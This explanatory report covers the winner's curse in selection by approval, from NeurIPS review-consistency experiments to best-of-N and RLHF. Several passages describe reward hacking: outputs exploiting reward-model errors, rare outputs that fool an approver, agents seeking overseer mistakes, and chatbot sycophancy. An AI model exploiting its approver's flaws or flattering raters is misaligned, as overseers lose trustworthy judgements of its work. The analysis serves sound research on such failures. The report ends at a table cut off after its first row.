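# Why strong selection concentrates on the mistakes of a human approver

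## How selection by approval works

Selection by approval means gathering several candidates, having an approver rate them, and keeping those rated highest. The approver may be a person, a panel or another model. Journals choose papers this way, funders choose proposals, and employers choose staff. AI developers also use it to choose which of a model's outputs to use or train on. Approvers make mistakes, and a candidate they overrate is more likely to win than an equally good one they underrate. Winners therefore tend to be overrated, an effect called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated what the item was worth.

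In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) prompted the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. Only about 5% remained after they removed near-duplicates. The model then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and the ideas with the most wins went forward. 79 expert researchers scored AI and human proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which were which, and rated the AI's ideas as more novel. The automatic ranking was a weak filter. In a test on real conference submissions, the same model picked the accepted paper over the rejected one in 71.4% of pairs. When one of the researchers redid the ranking by hand, only 17 of the 49 ideas chosen matched the model's choices.

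Suppose a laboratory now funds the proposal with the highest approval score, or trains the AI to write more proposals like it. The laboratory wants true quality, meaning how good the research turns out to be once it is done. The approval score is the reviewers' estimate of that quality. The overstatement is the winning proposal's approval score minus its true quality.

In a follow-up experiment, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, and had experts review the resulting papers blind. From proposal to paper, the average overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it did. The experimenters assigned the ideas at random and not by score,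 so the larger fall did not come from selecting ideas that had scored high by luck. Reviewers overrated the AI proposals as a group. The second set of scores is still opinion, though better informed, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

### Noise, shared error and exploitable error

An approval score is true quality plus error. The source of the error matters because a remedy for one source may have no effect on another.

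Noise is error that differs at random from one reviewer or occasion to the next. If two doctors examine the same patient and reach different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, as the management scholar Olivier Sibony points out in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. These differences can be large. The book *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years. A single judge also varies from day to day, for example in attentiveness.

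Shared error is error that all the reviewers in use make in the same direction. Sibony gives the example of a kitchen renovation. If several people estimate how long it will take, their answers will differ, but nearly all will be too short. Averaging the answers cancels some of the noise but does not reduce their shared optimism.

Exploitable error is error that a candidate, or the process producing candidates, can cause, either deliberately or through training. For example, a teacher who gives longer essays higher marks may judge well for a while, because students who know more tend to write more. Once students notice the habit and start padding, length becomes a much weaker sign of knowledge, and the marks are wrong in a way that the students control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for AI. An automated scorer may learn to favour long answers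 because informative answers are often long, and selecting on its scores then makes answers longer without making them better. Si and colleagues had a similar concern, that researchers can signal quality through writing habits such as adding more examples, so they had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style before review.

These categories overlap. If every teacher in a school overvalues length, the error is both shared and exploitable. A personal quirk can also be noise in one setting and exploitable in another. Sibony and Sunstein count stable differences in taste between judges as noise, often the largest part of it, because a defendant cannot know which judge will hear the case. But if the same person reviews every candidate, the quirk favours the same kind of candidate every time, and anyone who learns of it can use it. A fixed scoring program always gives the same input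 the same score, which removes one source of noise but makes its mistakes equally repeatable, so a process that finds one can keep using it.

### The winner's curse with three options

Selection overstates the winner's value even when nobody exploits the evaluator's errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions, gave this effect one of its common names and illustrated it with three options, each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. The errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so each estimate, taken alone, is right on average.

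The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 from an option that is worth zero. If a reviewer scores proposals from 1 to 10 with errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the top-scored of three equally good proposals will look 0.85 points better than it is, on average. With ten proposals, it will look 1.54 points better.

The direction of the effect does not depend on the options being equal or on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which compares the option that wins with the option that is truly best:

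- The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score, or it would not have won.
- The winner's true value is at most as high as the best option's true value.
- The winner's score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's score exceeds its own.
- The best option's error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. The winner's average overstatement is therefore zero or more.

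Options of equal value are the worst case. Suppose instead that the three options are worth −1, 0 and +1, with the same errors as before. The analyst now picks the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% by drawing lots, but still overestimates the winner by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised this last figure from 0.22 in a correction to the original paper, after a consultant alerted them to a fault in their simulation. Despite the curse, picking the top score is better than picking at random here, but the analyst would be wrong to take that score as the option's true value.

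An error that affects every option equally cannot change which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If the estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but their ranking stays the same. They illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one unit. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overestimated by half a unit on average. If the errors always match, the average is zero.

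Reviewers can share an error that doesn't affect all candidates equally. If they score everyone one point too high, the scores are inflated but the right candidates still win. The panel will choose confident writers, however, if its reviewers give an extra point for confident prose.

### Three ways to select an AI by approval

The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the AI unchanged. The AI writes N answers to the same request, a scorer rates each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used. A person could do the scoring, but reading N answers to every request is slow, so developers normally use a reward model, a model trained to predict human approval. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical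 review of the field, best-of-N needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but a larger N can make it easier to find answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. If all the answers are equally good and the errors are independent, this is Smith and Winkler's example with N options instead of three. The problem also occurs outside text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) put errors into the simulator that rates a robot's candidate movements and found that a larger N favoured over-optimistic scores.

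Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the AI itself. Developers typically show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train a reward model on those choices. The AI then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the AI so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the usual goal of this training in a form that amounts to maximising

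average score − (1/λ) × distance from the original model

The distance term (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalises the AI for straying far from how it answered before training. The number λ sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores. The exact solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(λ × score)

If two answers were equally likely before training and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scored answer is e^λ times as likely as the other after training, or about 7.4 times when λ is 2. The multiplier is the same whether the extra point reflects better quality or a mistake by the reward model. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows why RLHF and best-of-N can be analysed together. Khalaf and colleagues treat them as versions of one optimisation problem and trace the damage in both to the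 winner's curse.

Best-of-N leaves the AI unchanged, so picking an overrated answer to one request doesn't affect how the AI answers the next. RLHF trains the AI to produce more answers of whatever kind scored well, so a recurring mistake in the reward model can become a habit of the AI, even though nobody, including the AI, set out to exploit it.

The remaining method builds approval into how the AI makes decisions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in 2014, calling it an approval-directed agent. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate anything in practice, so one person can oversee many agents. The drawback is that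 when Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think good, even if it could find better ones.

Christiano accepts this drawback because of how he expects such an agent to fail. An agent that pursues a badly specified goal may work against its users and conceal the fact, whereas an agent whose overseer rates carelessly would just do careless work. But he also recognises that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent that maximises Hugh's approval might find those actions and take them. Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed too, arguing that Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes. He thinks the most important question to follow up is probably whether anyone can build a capable agent like this without goal-directed behaviour emerging. Arthur also works from predictions of Hugh's ratings,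 which adds a second source of error. An action can rank first because Hugh would overrate it or because Arthur overestimates Hugh's rating, and choosing the top-ranked action favours both errors.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have since turned a related idea into a training method. In *MONA*, they reward each of an agent's steps according to how useful the overseer expects it to be, and give the agent no credit for what happens later. They prove that this removes the agent's incentive to use one step to set up undeserved rewards at a later one. The agent still gains from making a human rater think the current step will turn out well, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot eliminate sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

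### Why grants, journals and hiring are informative

Funders, journals and employers have relied on fallible approvers for decades, and some have checked the results. Sending the same submissions to a second panel shows how much of a decision was noise. Counting what a funded project produced, or rerunning a published experiment, shows whether high scores meant high quality. Such checks take a lot of work. The 43 projects in Si and colleagues' follow-up took experts an average of 103 hours each, more than 4,000 hours in total, before anyone reviewed them.

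The comparison with AI is imperfect. A funding panel chooses among the proposals that people had time to write, while an AI can write thousands on a single topic, so there are far more errors to select from. Applicants also adapt more slowly, because they learn what reviewers like from a few decisions and colleagues' advice, whereas an AI in training receives a score for each of a very large number of attempts. The older institutions are therefore a better guide to noise and shared error than to exploitable error, which is probably a bigger problem with AI. Hiring is closest to the AI case because job applicants can see the interviewer, have a strong reason to please, and can practise.

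## Calculating how much error selection picks up

How far the winner's score overstates its quality depends on how widely the scores vary, how much of that variation reflects true quality, and how many candidates there are. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, a short formula combines all three.

### The normal model

Suppose the errors in the approval scores average zero and do not depend on quality. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, and let h² be the share of their variance that comes from quality. For example, if quality has a variance of 0.55 and error has a variance of 0.45, the scores have a variance of 1 and h² is 0.55.

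The derivation takes three steps:

- The highest of N scores is, on average, σκ(N) above the mean score. Here κ(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
- High scorers tend to be both better and luckier than average. In the normal model, a fraction h² of a candidate's lead over the mean is quality, on average, and the rest is error. With h² at 0.55, a candidate that scores 2 points above the mean is on average 1.1 points better than the typical candidate, and the other 0.9 points are error.
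- The winner's lead splits in the same proportion. The candidates are independent, so the losing scores contain no further information about the winner's quality.

On average, therefore:

true gain = h² × σ × κ(N)

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ(N)

The true gain is how much better the winner is than an average candidate.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this result for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite with the best test score. The formula for the true gain is much older. Animal and plant breeders call it the breeder's equation and use it to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Hu and Tang checked the formula by measuring the best rewrite's lead on the questions used to choose it, and again on separate questions. Across nine setups, the share of the lead that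 remained on the separate questions differed from the normal model's prediction by 0.064 on average. The model overestimated this share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because quality then no longer followed a bell curve.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, expresses the overstatement in terms of the error instead of the score, as the standard deviation of the error × √(1 − h²) × κ(N). If all the candidates are equally good, h² is zero, and when the errors have a standard deviation of one point, the overstatement for the best of ten is Smith and Winkler's 1.54 points. If the errors stay the same size but quality varies enough to make h² 0.55, the overstatement falls to 1.03 points, because good candidates need less favorable error to win.

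### A worked example at reliability 0.55

Arbuzov gives a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 between the scores of two committees that reviewed the same papers for the AI conference NeurIPS, so 0.55 is a realistic reliability for a panel of experts. The table uses this value for h². Its results are in standard deviations of the score and were calculated from unrounded values of κ.

| Candidates (N) | κ(N) | True gain | Overstatement |
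|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.12 | 1.73 |

Suppose scores average 5 out of 10 and have a standard deviation of one point. The best of four proposals will score about 6.0 and have a true quality of about 5.6. The best of 10,000 will score about 8.9 and have a true quality of about 7.1.

Both columns grow with N at the same rate, so error makes up 45% of the winner's lead whether there are four candidates or 10,000. In the normal model, then, stronger selection picks up more error but also proportionally more quality.

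The growth is also slow. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for any N from 2 to 100 million:

κ(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

For a million candidates it gives 4.87, only about one more than for 10,000. Hu and Tang warn against a more common shortcut, √(2 ln N), which is accurate only for very large N and gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four candidates.

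Reliability overestimates h² if reviewers share errors. A second panel that makes the same mistake as the first will give similar scores, so the mistake counts towards reliability as if it were quality. If 0.15 of the 0.55 is shared error, h² is 0.40. The best of 10,000 is then 1.54 standard deviations better than average instead of 2.12, and its score overstates its quality by 2.31 standard deviations.

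### Whether disappointment does any harm

A laboratory that funds the top-scored proposal may not care that the score was too high, because that proposal may still be the best choice available. The pairwise ranking that Si and colleagues used could pick winners without estimating how good any idea was, so it gave no estimate that the winning ideas could fall short of.

Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three options also show that an analyst can be disappointed without having chosen badly. Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good and no choice can be wrong. When each option is better than the next by two standard deviations of the error, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

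Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the objection is right if the noise is independent of quality and has thin tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. Under these conditions, which normal noise meets, adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality. In the worked example, the winner among 10,000 proposals is much better than the winner among four, even though its score is further from its true quality.

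Even then, disappointment does harm when a decision depends on the score itself and not just on the ranking. If the laboratory should fund only proposals with a true quality of at least 8, the highest-scoring of 10,000 proposals appears to qualify with a score of 8.9, but its expected quality is 7.1. The laboratory should probably not fund it, even though it was a sensible choice among the 10,000.

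The same problem arises when an organisation adopts any change that tests better than what it already has. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes things worse by one standard deviation of the test's noise. It looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so a harmful change appears to be a gain of about half a standard deviation. If four equally harmful changes compete and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 50%, and with 16 changes it is 94%. Here, having more candidates makes a bad decision more likely, even though the noise is normally distributed and equal for every candidate.

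### When some candidates are harder to judge than others

The defence of picking the top score also depends on the approver judging every candidate about equally well. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box is exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. The noisy labels are right on average, but with nine of them, one was likely to be far too high.

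Unequal noise can also limit the quality that selection achieves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an approver who scores very good and very bad candidates perfectly but is unsure about those in the middle. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for everyone else. An average candidate scores above 5 about 0.6% of the time. An excellent candidate scores above 5 only if its quality is above 5, which is true of about one candidate in 3.5 million. Almost all candidates with scores above 5 therefore come from the middle group. As the threshold rises further, the expected quality of the candidates that pass it approaches one standard deviation above average, the top of the middle group. With equal normal noise for everyone, expected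 quality would keep rising. The paper gives the limit as average quality, but candidates at the top of the middle group are far more likely than average ones to pass a very high threshold.

Gui and colleagues also prove that if the noise is normal but its size depends on quality, the winner's expected quality approaches the level at which the noise is greatest as the number of candidates grows. If the approver is least certain about bad candidates, picking the top score eventually does worse than picking at random. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this. In one of the paper's simulations, the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet beyond some point adding candidates made the winner worse.

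For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where that point is. Suppose both groups of scores are normal, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few candidates, the higher average matters most and selection helps. With many, the wider spread matters most, and the top score almost always belongs to a wrong answer. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

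N* = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ]

If correct answers average 7 points with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, N* is about 90. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, N* is about 66 million. So a small change in how uncertain the approver is about wrong answers can decide whether selection is safe at any realistic scale. Yano and colleagues had several reward models score 10,000 AI answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which makes strong selection dangerous.

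### Errors with heavier tails than quality

In a normal distribution, each further step from the average is much less likely than the one before. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are still rare but far more common than in a normal distribution.

If scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a candidate two points better than average is about 32,000 times as likely as an average candidate to score more than 6 points above average. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, with the chance of an error larger than x shrinking in proportion to 1/x³, the better candidate is only 3.4 times as likely to score above 6, and only 1.1 times as likely to score above 60. A higher score is therefore stronger evidence of quality when errors are thin-tailed, as in the normal case, but when they are heavy-tailed an extreme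 score is mostly evidence of an extreme error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected quality of candidates above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If errors are thin-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. Gui and colleagues find an intermediate case in which the tail of the error shrinks exponentially, more slowly than a normal tail, and the winner's quality rises to a plateau.

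The damage from heavy tails may appear only at very large N. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are heavier than a normal distribution's and get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's quality peaked and then fell within 512 candidates. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although it must eventually fall back to the average.

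RLHF is more vulnerable to heavy tails than best-of-N because training can make an extreme output much more common. Suppose an AI writes a certain worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. If training raises its frequency to one in 1,000, the average score rises by about 10 points, while the AI's distance from its original behaviour grows by only about 0.006. The distance penalty in the usual training goal would barely increase. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, an AI can reach any average score this way while staying as close as desired to the original model.

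*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that, for a broad family of distributions, the highest score best-of-N can reach grows no faster than a power of log N. This family includes moderately heavy tails but not the heaviest. Best-of-N therefore avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart that is possible in RLHF.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for heavy tails. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, with one ambiguous result, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. Thin-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, thin-tailed errors. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that quality falls when optimisation goes too far, which should not happen if errors are both thin-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think quality probably falls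 because the errors depend on it. If so, unequal noise and exploitable error are more pressing concerns than heavy tails, at least for reward models like these.

### Rare outputs that fool the approver completely

An approver can be accurate on nearly everything and still have a blind spot. Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad but always gets the top score. Best-of-N picks such an output whenever at least one appears among the N candidates, and the chance of that is

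1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

If one output in 10,000 triggers the approver's flaw, the chance that at least one candidate triggers it is about 1% for best-of-100, 10% for best-of-1,000 and 63% for best-of-10,000, even though the approver is the same in each case.

The flaw can more than cancel the gain from selection. If the fooling outputs in the worked example at reliability 0.55 are three standard deviations worse than average, best-of-100 still gives an average true gain of 1.34, only slightly below the 1.38 it would give without the flaw. Best-of-1,000 gives 1.33, so ten times as many candidates bring no benefit. Best-of-10,000 gives −1.12, much worse than picking at random.

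A developer who tried best-of-100 would see good results on average, with an output that fools the approver in about one trial in 100. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw affecting a fraction δ of outputs has little effect until N, the number of candidates, approaches 1/δ. They advise against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the number of candidates tested.

They also checked whether real reward models give top scores to wrong answers, using public data on 13 models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than the average answer. In the other six, all of which involved writing code, they were correct less often. With three of those reward models, selection lowered the share of correct programs as soon as there was more than one candidate, and by 8 to 17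 percentage points with 32 candidates. Selection from a few dozen candidates therefore usually helps, and the exceptions are easy to find by checking the top-scored answers. A pool of 32 answers per question is too small to reveal much about flaws that affect one output in 10,000.

### Yes-or-no approval

Many approvers only accept or reject, as when a program passes or fails its tests, or a reviewer signs off a plan or sends it back. Suppose 1% of an AI's outputs are correct, and the approver misjudges 5% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are correct. The approver accepts 95 of these, along with 495 of the 9,900 incorrect outputs, so only 95 of the 590 approved outputs, or 16%, are correct.

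An approved output's 16% chance of being correct is a large improvement on 1%, but drawing more candidates cannot raise it. It takes about 17 attempts on average to get one approved output. Further attempts produce more approved outputs, but the approver cannot tell them apart, so each still has the same chance of being correct. If the approver scored outputs instead, a larger pool would let them require a higher score.

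Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that wrongly accepting bad outputs limits accuracy however many candidates there are, while wrongly rejecting good ones mainly slows the search. In the example, 16.1% of approved outputs are correct. If the approver never rejected a correct output, that share would rise only to 16.8%. Halving the rate of wrongful acceptance, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise it to 28%, and cutting that rate to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

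Real approvers can have error rates much higher than 5%. Agrawal and colleagues list results for five models used to judge individual steps in a chain of reasoning, which rejected between 21% and 74% of the wrong steps. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. If it made mistakes at those rates on whole outputs, and 1% of the outputs were correct, only 1.4% of those it approved would be correct.

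The ceiling also depends on how often the AI's candidates are correct. If 30% of outputs are correct instead of 1%, then 89% of the outputs that the approver with 5% errors accepts are correct. Approval is therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems, where correct outputs are rare. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared automatic marking of AI-written solutions with marking by hand. Wrongful acceptance was more common on harder sets of problems. Both measures of accuracy generally improved as N grew, but the gap between them persisted.

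In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied AI models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of incomplete tests. They concluded that no number of attempts lets a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When they included a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten.

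## Measuring an approver's noise by repeating the review

The reliability of 0.55 in the worked example comes from an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The procedure is as follows:

- Choose a random sample of candidates before anyone has reviewed them. A sample of disputed candidates would exaggerate the disagreement.
- Give each candidate to two committees that have no members in common and do not communicate.
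- Let each committee score and decide as if it were the only one, ideally without knowing about the experiment.
- Compare the scores and the decisions.

If the two committees' errors are independent, only quality can make their scores rise and fall together, so

correlation between committees = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This is h² from the normal model.

### The NeurIPS experiments

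NeurIPS has run this experiment twice. In 2014 its program chairs split the reviewers at random into two groups and assigned 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both, and 166 of these completed both reviews (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicated, but the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, did. In 2021 the conference duplicated 10% of its 9,122 submissions, this time without telling anyone on the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

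| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Inconsistent decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Inconsistent decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances not repeated | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation of mean scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The 23% inconsistency should be compared with chance, because both committees reject most papers and would often agree even if they decided at random. The 2021 committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, compared with 77% if it had chosen at random. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time.

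Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could have gone either way, and the inconsistency falls to 16.0% if these near misses count as agreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses the leaders called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about facts, as when one committee found an incorrect proof that the other had missed. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so unanimity on a single panel does not rule out noise.

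The 2014 estimate that a second committee would repeat half of the acceptances is uncertain, because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 of the duplicated papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share is between 38% and about 63%. Older accounts report less agreement because early commentators used the acceptance rate of the whole conference, which was lower than the rate for the duplicated papers. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015), for example, uses an early figure in which the second committee rejected 60% of accepted papers.

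François shows that a very crude model can reproduce such results. The model assumes that 56% of submissions meet basic standards and that each committee accepts 40% of those at random. Fitted to the final counts, it has about 52% meeting the standards and each committee accepting half of those at random. Two adjustable numbers can match any two results, so the fit does not prove that committees behave this way. But it does show that the decisions alone are compatible with committees that can recognise competent work but cannot rank it.

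The 2021 experiment has two flaws that bias its measured inconsistency in opposite directions. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) points out that the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew, which count as agreement although no committee decided on them. Excluding them raises the inconsistency to 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into answering the reviewers who had scored them higher, and for 50 papers they replied only to those reviewers, which probably made the committees disagree more.

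Submissions had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments, yet the results barely changed. Agreement was somewhat better in a much smaller trial at the algorithms conference ESA in 2018. According to the University of Freiburg, two committees each reviewed all 51 submissions to one track, and each accepted 11. Together they accepted 15 different papers, so they agreed on seven, and 36% of each committee's acceptances were not repeated by the other.

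### Disagreement about the best papers

NeurIPS selects some accepted papers for talks, called orals, and others for a lesser distinction, called spotlights. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers as orals or spotlights, the other chose 25, and they agreed on only three. On average, 88.8% of one committee's choices were missing from the other's list. Random choice would have given 96.9%, so by this measure the committees did only 8% better than chance, compared with 35% better for acceptance as a whole. In their first report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues noted that each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights. The six papers chosen as orals were all accepted by the other committee, but as ordinary posters.

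The 8% makes the committees' agreement look weaker than it was. If each committee had picked about 3% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on almost all of their picks, sharing 0.8 papers on average. They shared three, almost four times as many. But three is a very small count, so the true rate could be quite different.

Not all of this disagreement is noise in the reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues caution that choosing orals and spotlights may be more subjective than scoring a paper, because the chairs also consider how many people a talk would interest. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, find that if each committee had taken its highest-scoring papers, about 25% of the choices would have matched instead of 11%.

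Even 25% is only half the repeat rate for acceptance. Stricter selection lowers the repeat rate even when reviewers judge every paper equally accurately, because a paper usually needs a lucky error to clear a very high bar and seldom gets one twice. A low repeat rate at the top means that many papers of similar quality missed out, but the chosen papers can still be better on average than those on a longer list. In the normal model with a reliability of 0.55, the top 3% of papers by score are on average 1.24 standard deviations of the score better than a typical paper, compared with 0.73 for the top 23%.

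### The noise in a single review

A committee's score averages several reviews, so its reliability depends on the number of reviews. Comparing committees of different sizes therefore requires knowing how noisy a single review is.

Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 review score into three parts:

score = paper's quality + reviewer's offset + reviewer's opinion of this paper

They fitted this model to about 6,000 reviews. On the conference's ten-point scale, the part that reviewers share has a variance of 1.28. The offset, meaning how generous a reviewer is in general, has a variance of 0.24. The subjective part, which is specific to one reviewer's view of one paper, has a variance of 1.27. The chairs corrected for the offset, which left a score that was half shared and half subjective:

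1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50

Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But 0.50 is the reliability of one review, while 0.55 is the reliability of an average of at least three. Averaging three reviews divides the subjective variance by three, so the model predicts

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The committees agreed much less than that, even allowing for the standard error of 0.065. One possible reason is that the model compares reviewers within a committee, who may influence each other during discussion. The model would attribute the resulting agreement to the paper's quality, but a second committee would not share it. Huang found a similar gap with a model fitted to another conference's final scores. It predicted that two committees of four would disagree on 21.9% of papers, compared with the 26.6% observed at NeurIPS in 2021. Randomness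 in the area chairs' decisions could also explain that difference.

Arbuzov and colleagues therefore start from the observed 0.55. Let v be the noise variance of one review, as a multiple of the variance of quality. The average of k reviews then has a reliability of 1 / (1 + v/k). Setting k to 3 and the reliability to 0.55 gives

v = 3 × (1/0.55 − 1) = 2.45

The noise in a single review has about two and a half times the variance of quality, and the review's reliability is 0.29.

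A simulated conference with this noise repeats 50.5% of its acceptances, close to the rates in both experiments, although Arbuzov and colleagues did not fit the model to that result. The figure of 2.45 is approximate, and moving the correlation one standard error either way gives values from 1.9 to 3.2. The 2014 papers had about 3.6 reviews each, which would raise v to about 2.9. Huang's calculations from the 2021 correlation imply about 2.8 if each committee had four reviewers and 2.1 if it had three. All of these figures describe experts judging machine-learning papers, and another kind of approver would need its own measurement.

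The simulation also estimates how this much noise affects which papers are accepted. When the simulated conference accepts about a quarter of its papers, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% gets in 74% of the time, and about one accepted paper in ten comes from the bottom half. These figures come from a model because nobody knows how the real papers rank.

### Falling agreement at ICLR

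Repeating reviews takes a lot of work, and the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the conference's reviewing workload. Another method needs only the reviews that each paper already receives. It compares the disagreement among reviewers of the same paper to the differences between papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, November 2026) applies this method to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes its ratings. It uses first-round ratings, which reviewers give before most of the discussion.

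| Year | Papers | Correlation of two recorded ratings | Correlation of two readings (modelled) | Noise v (modelled) | Acceptances repeated in a rerun (modelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.245 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 56% |
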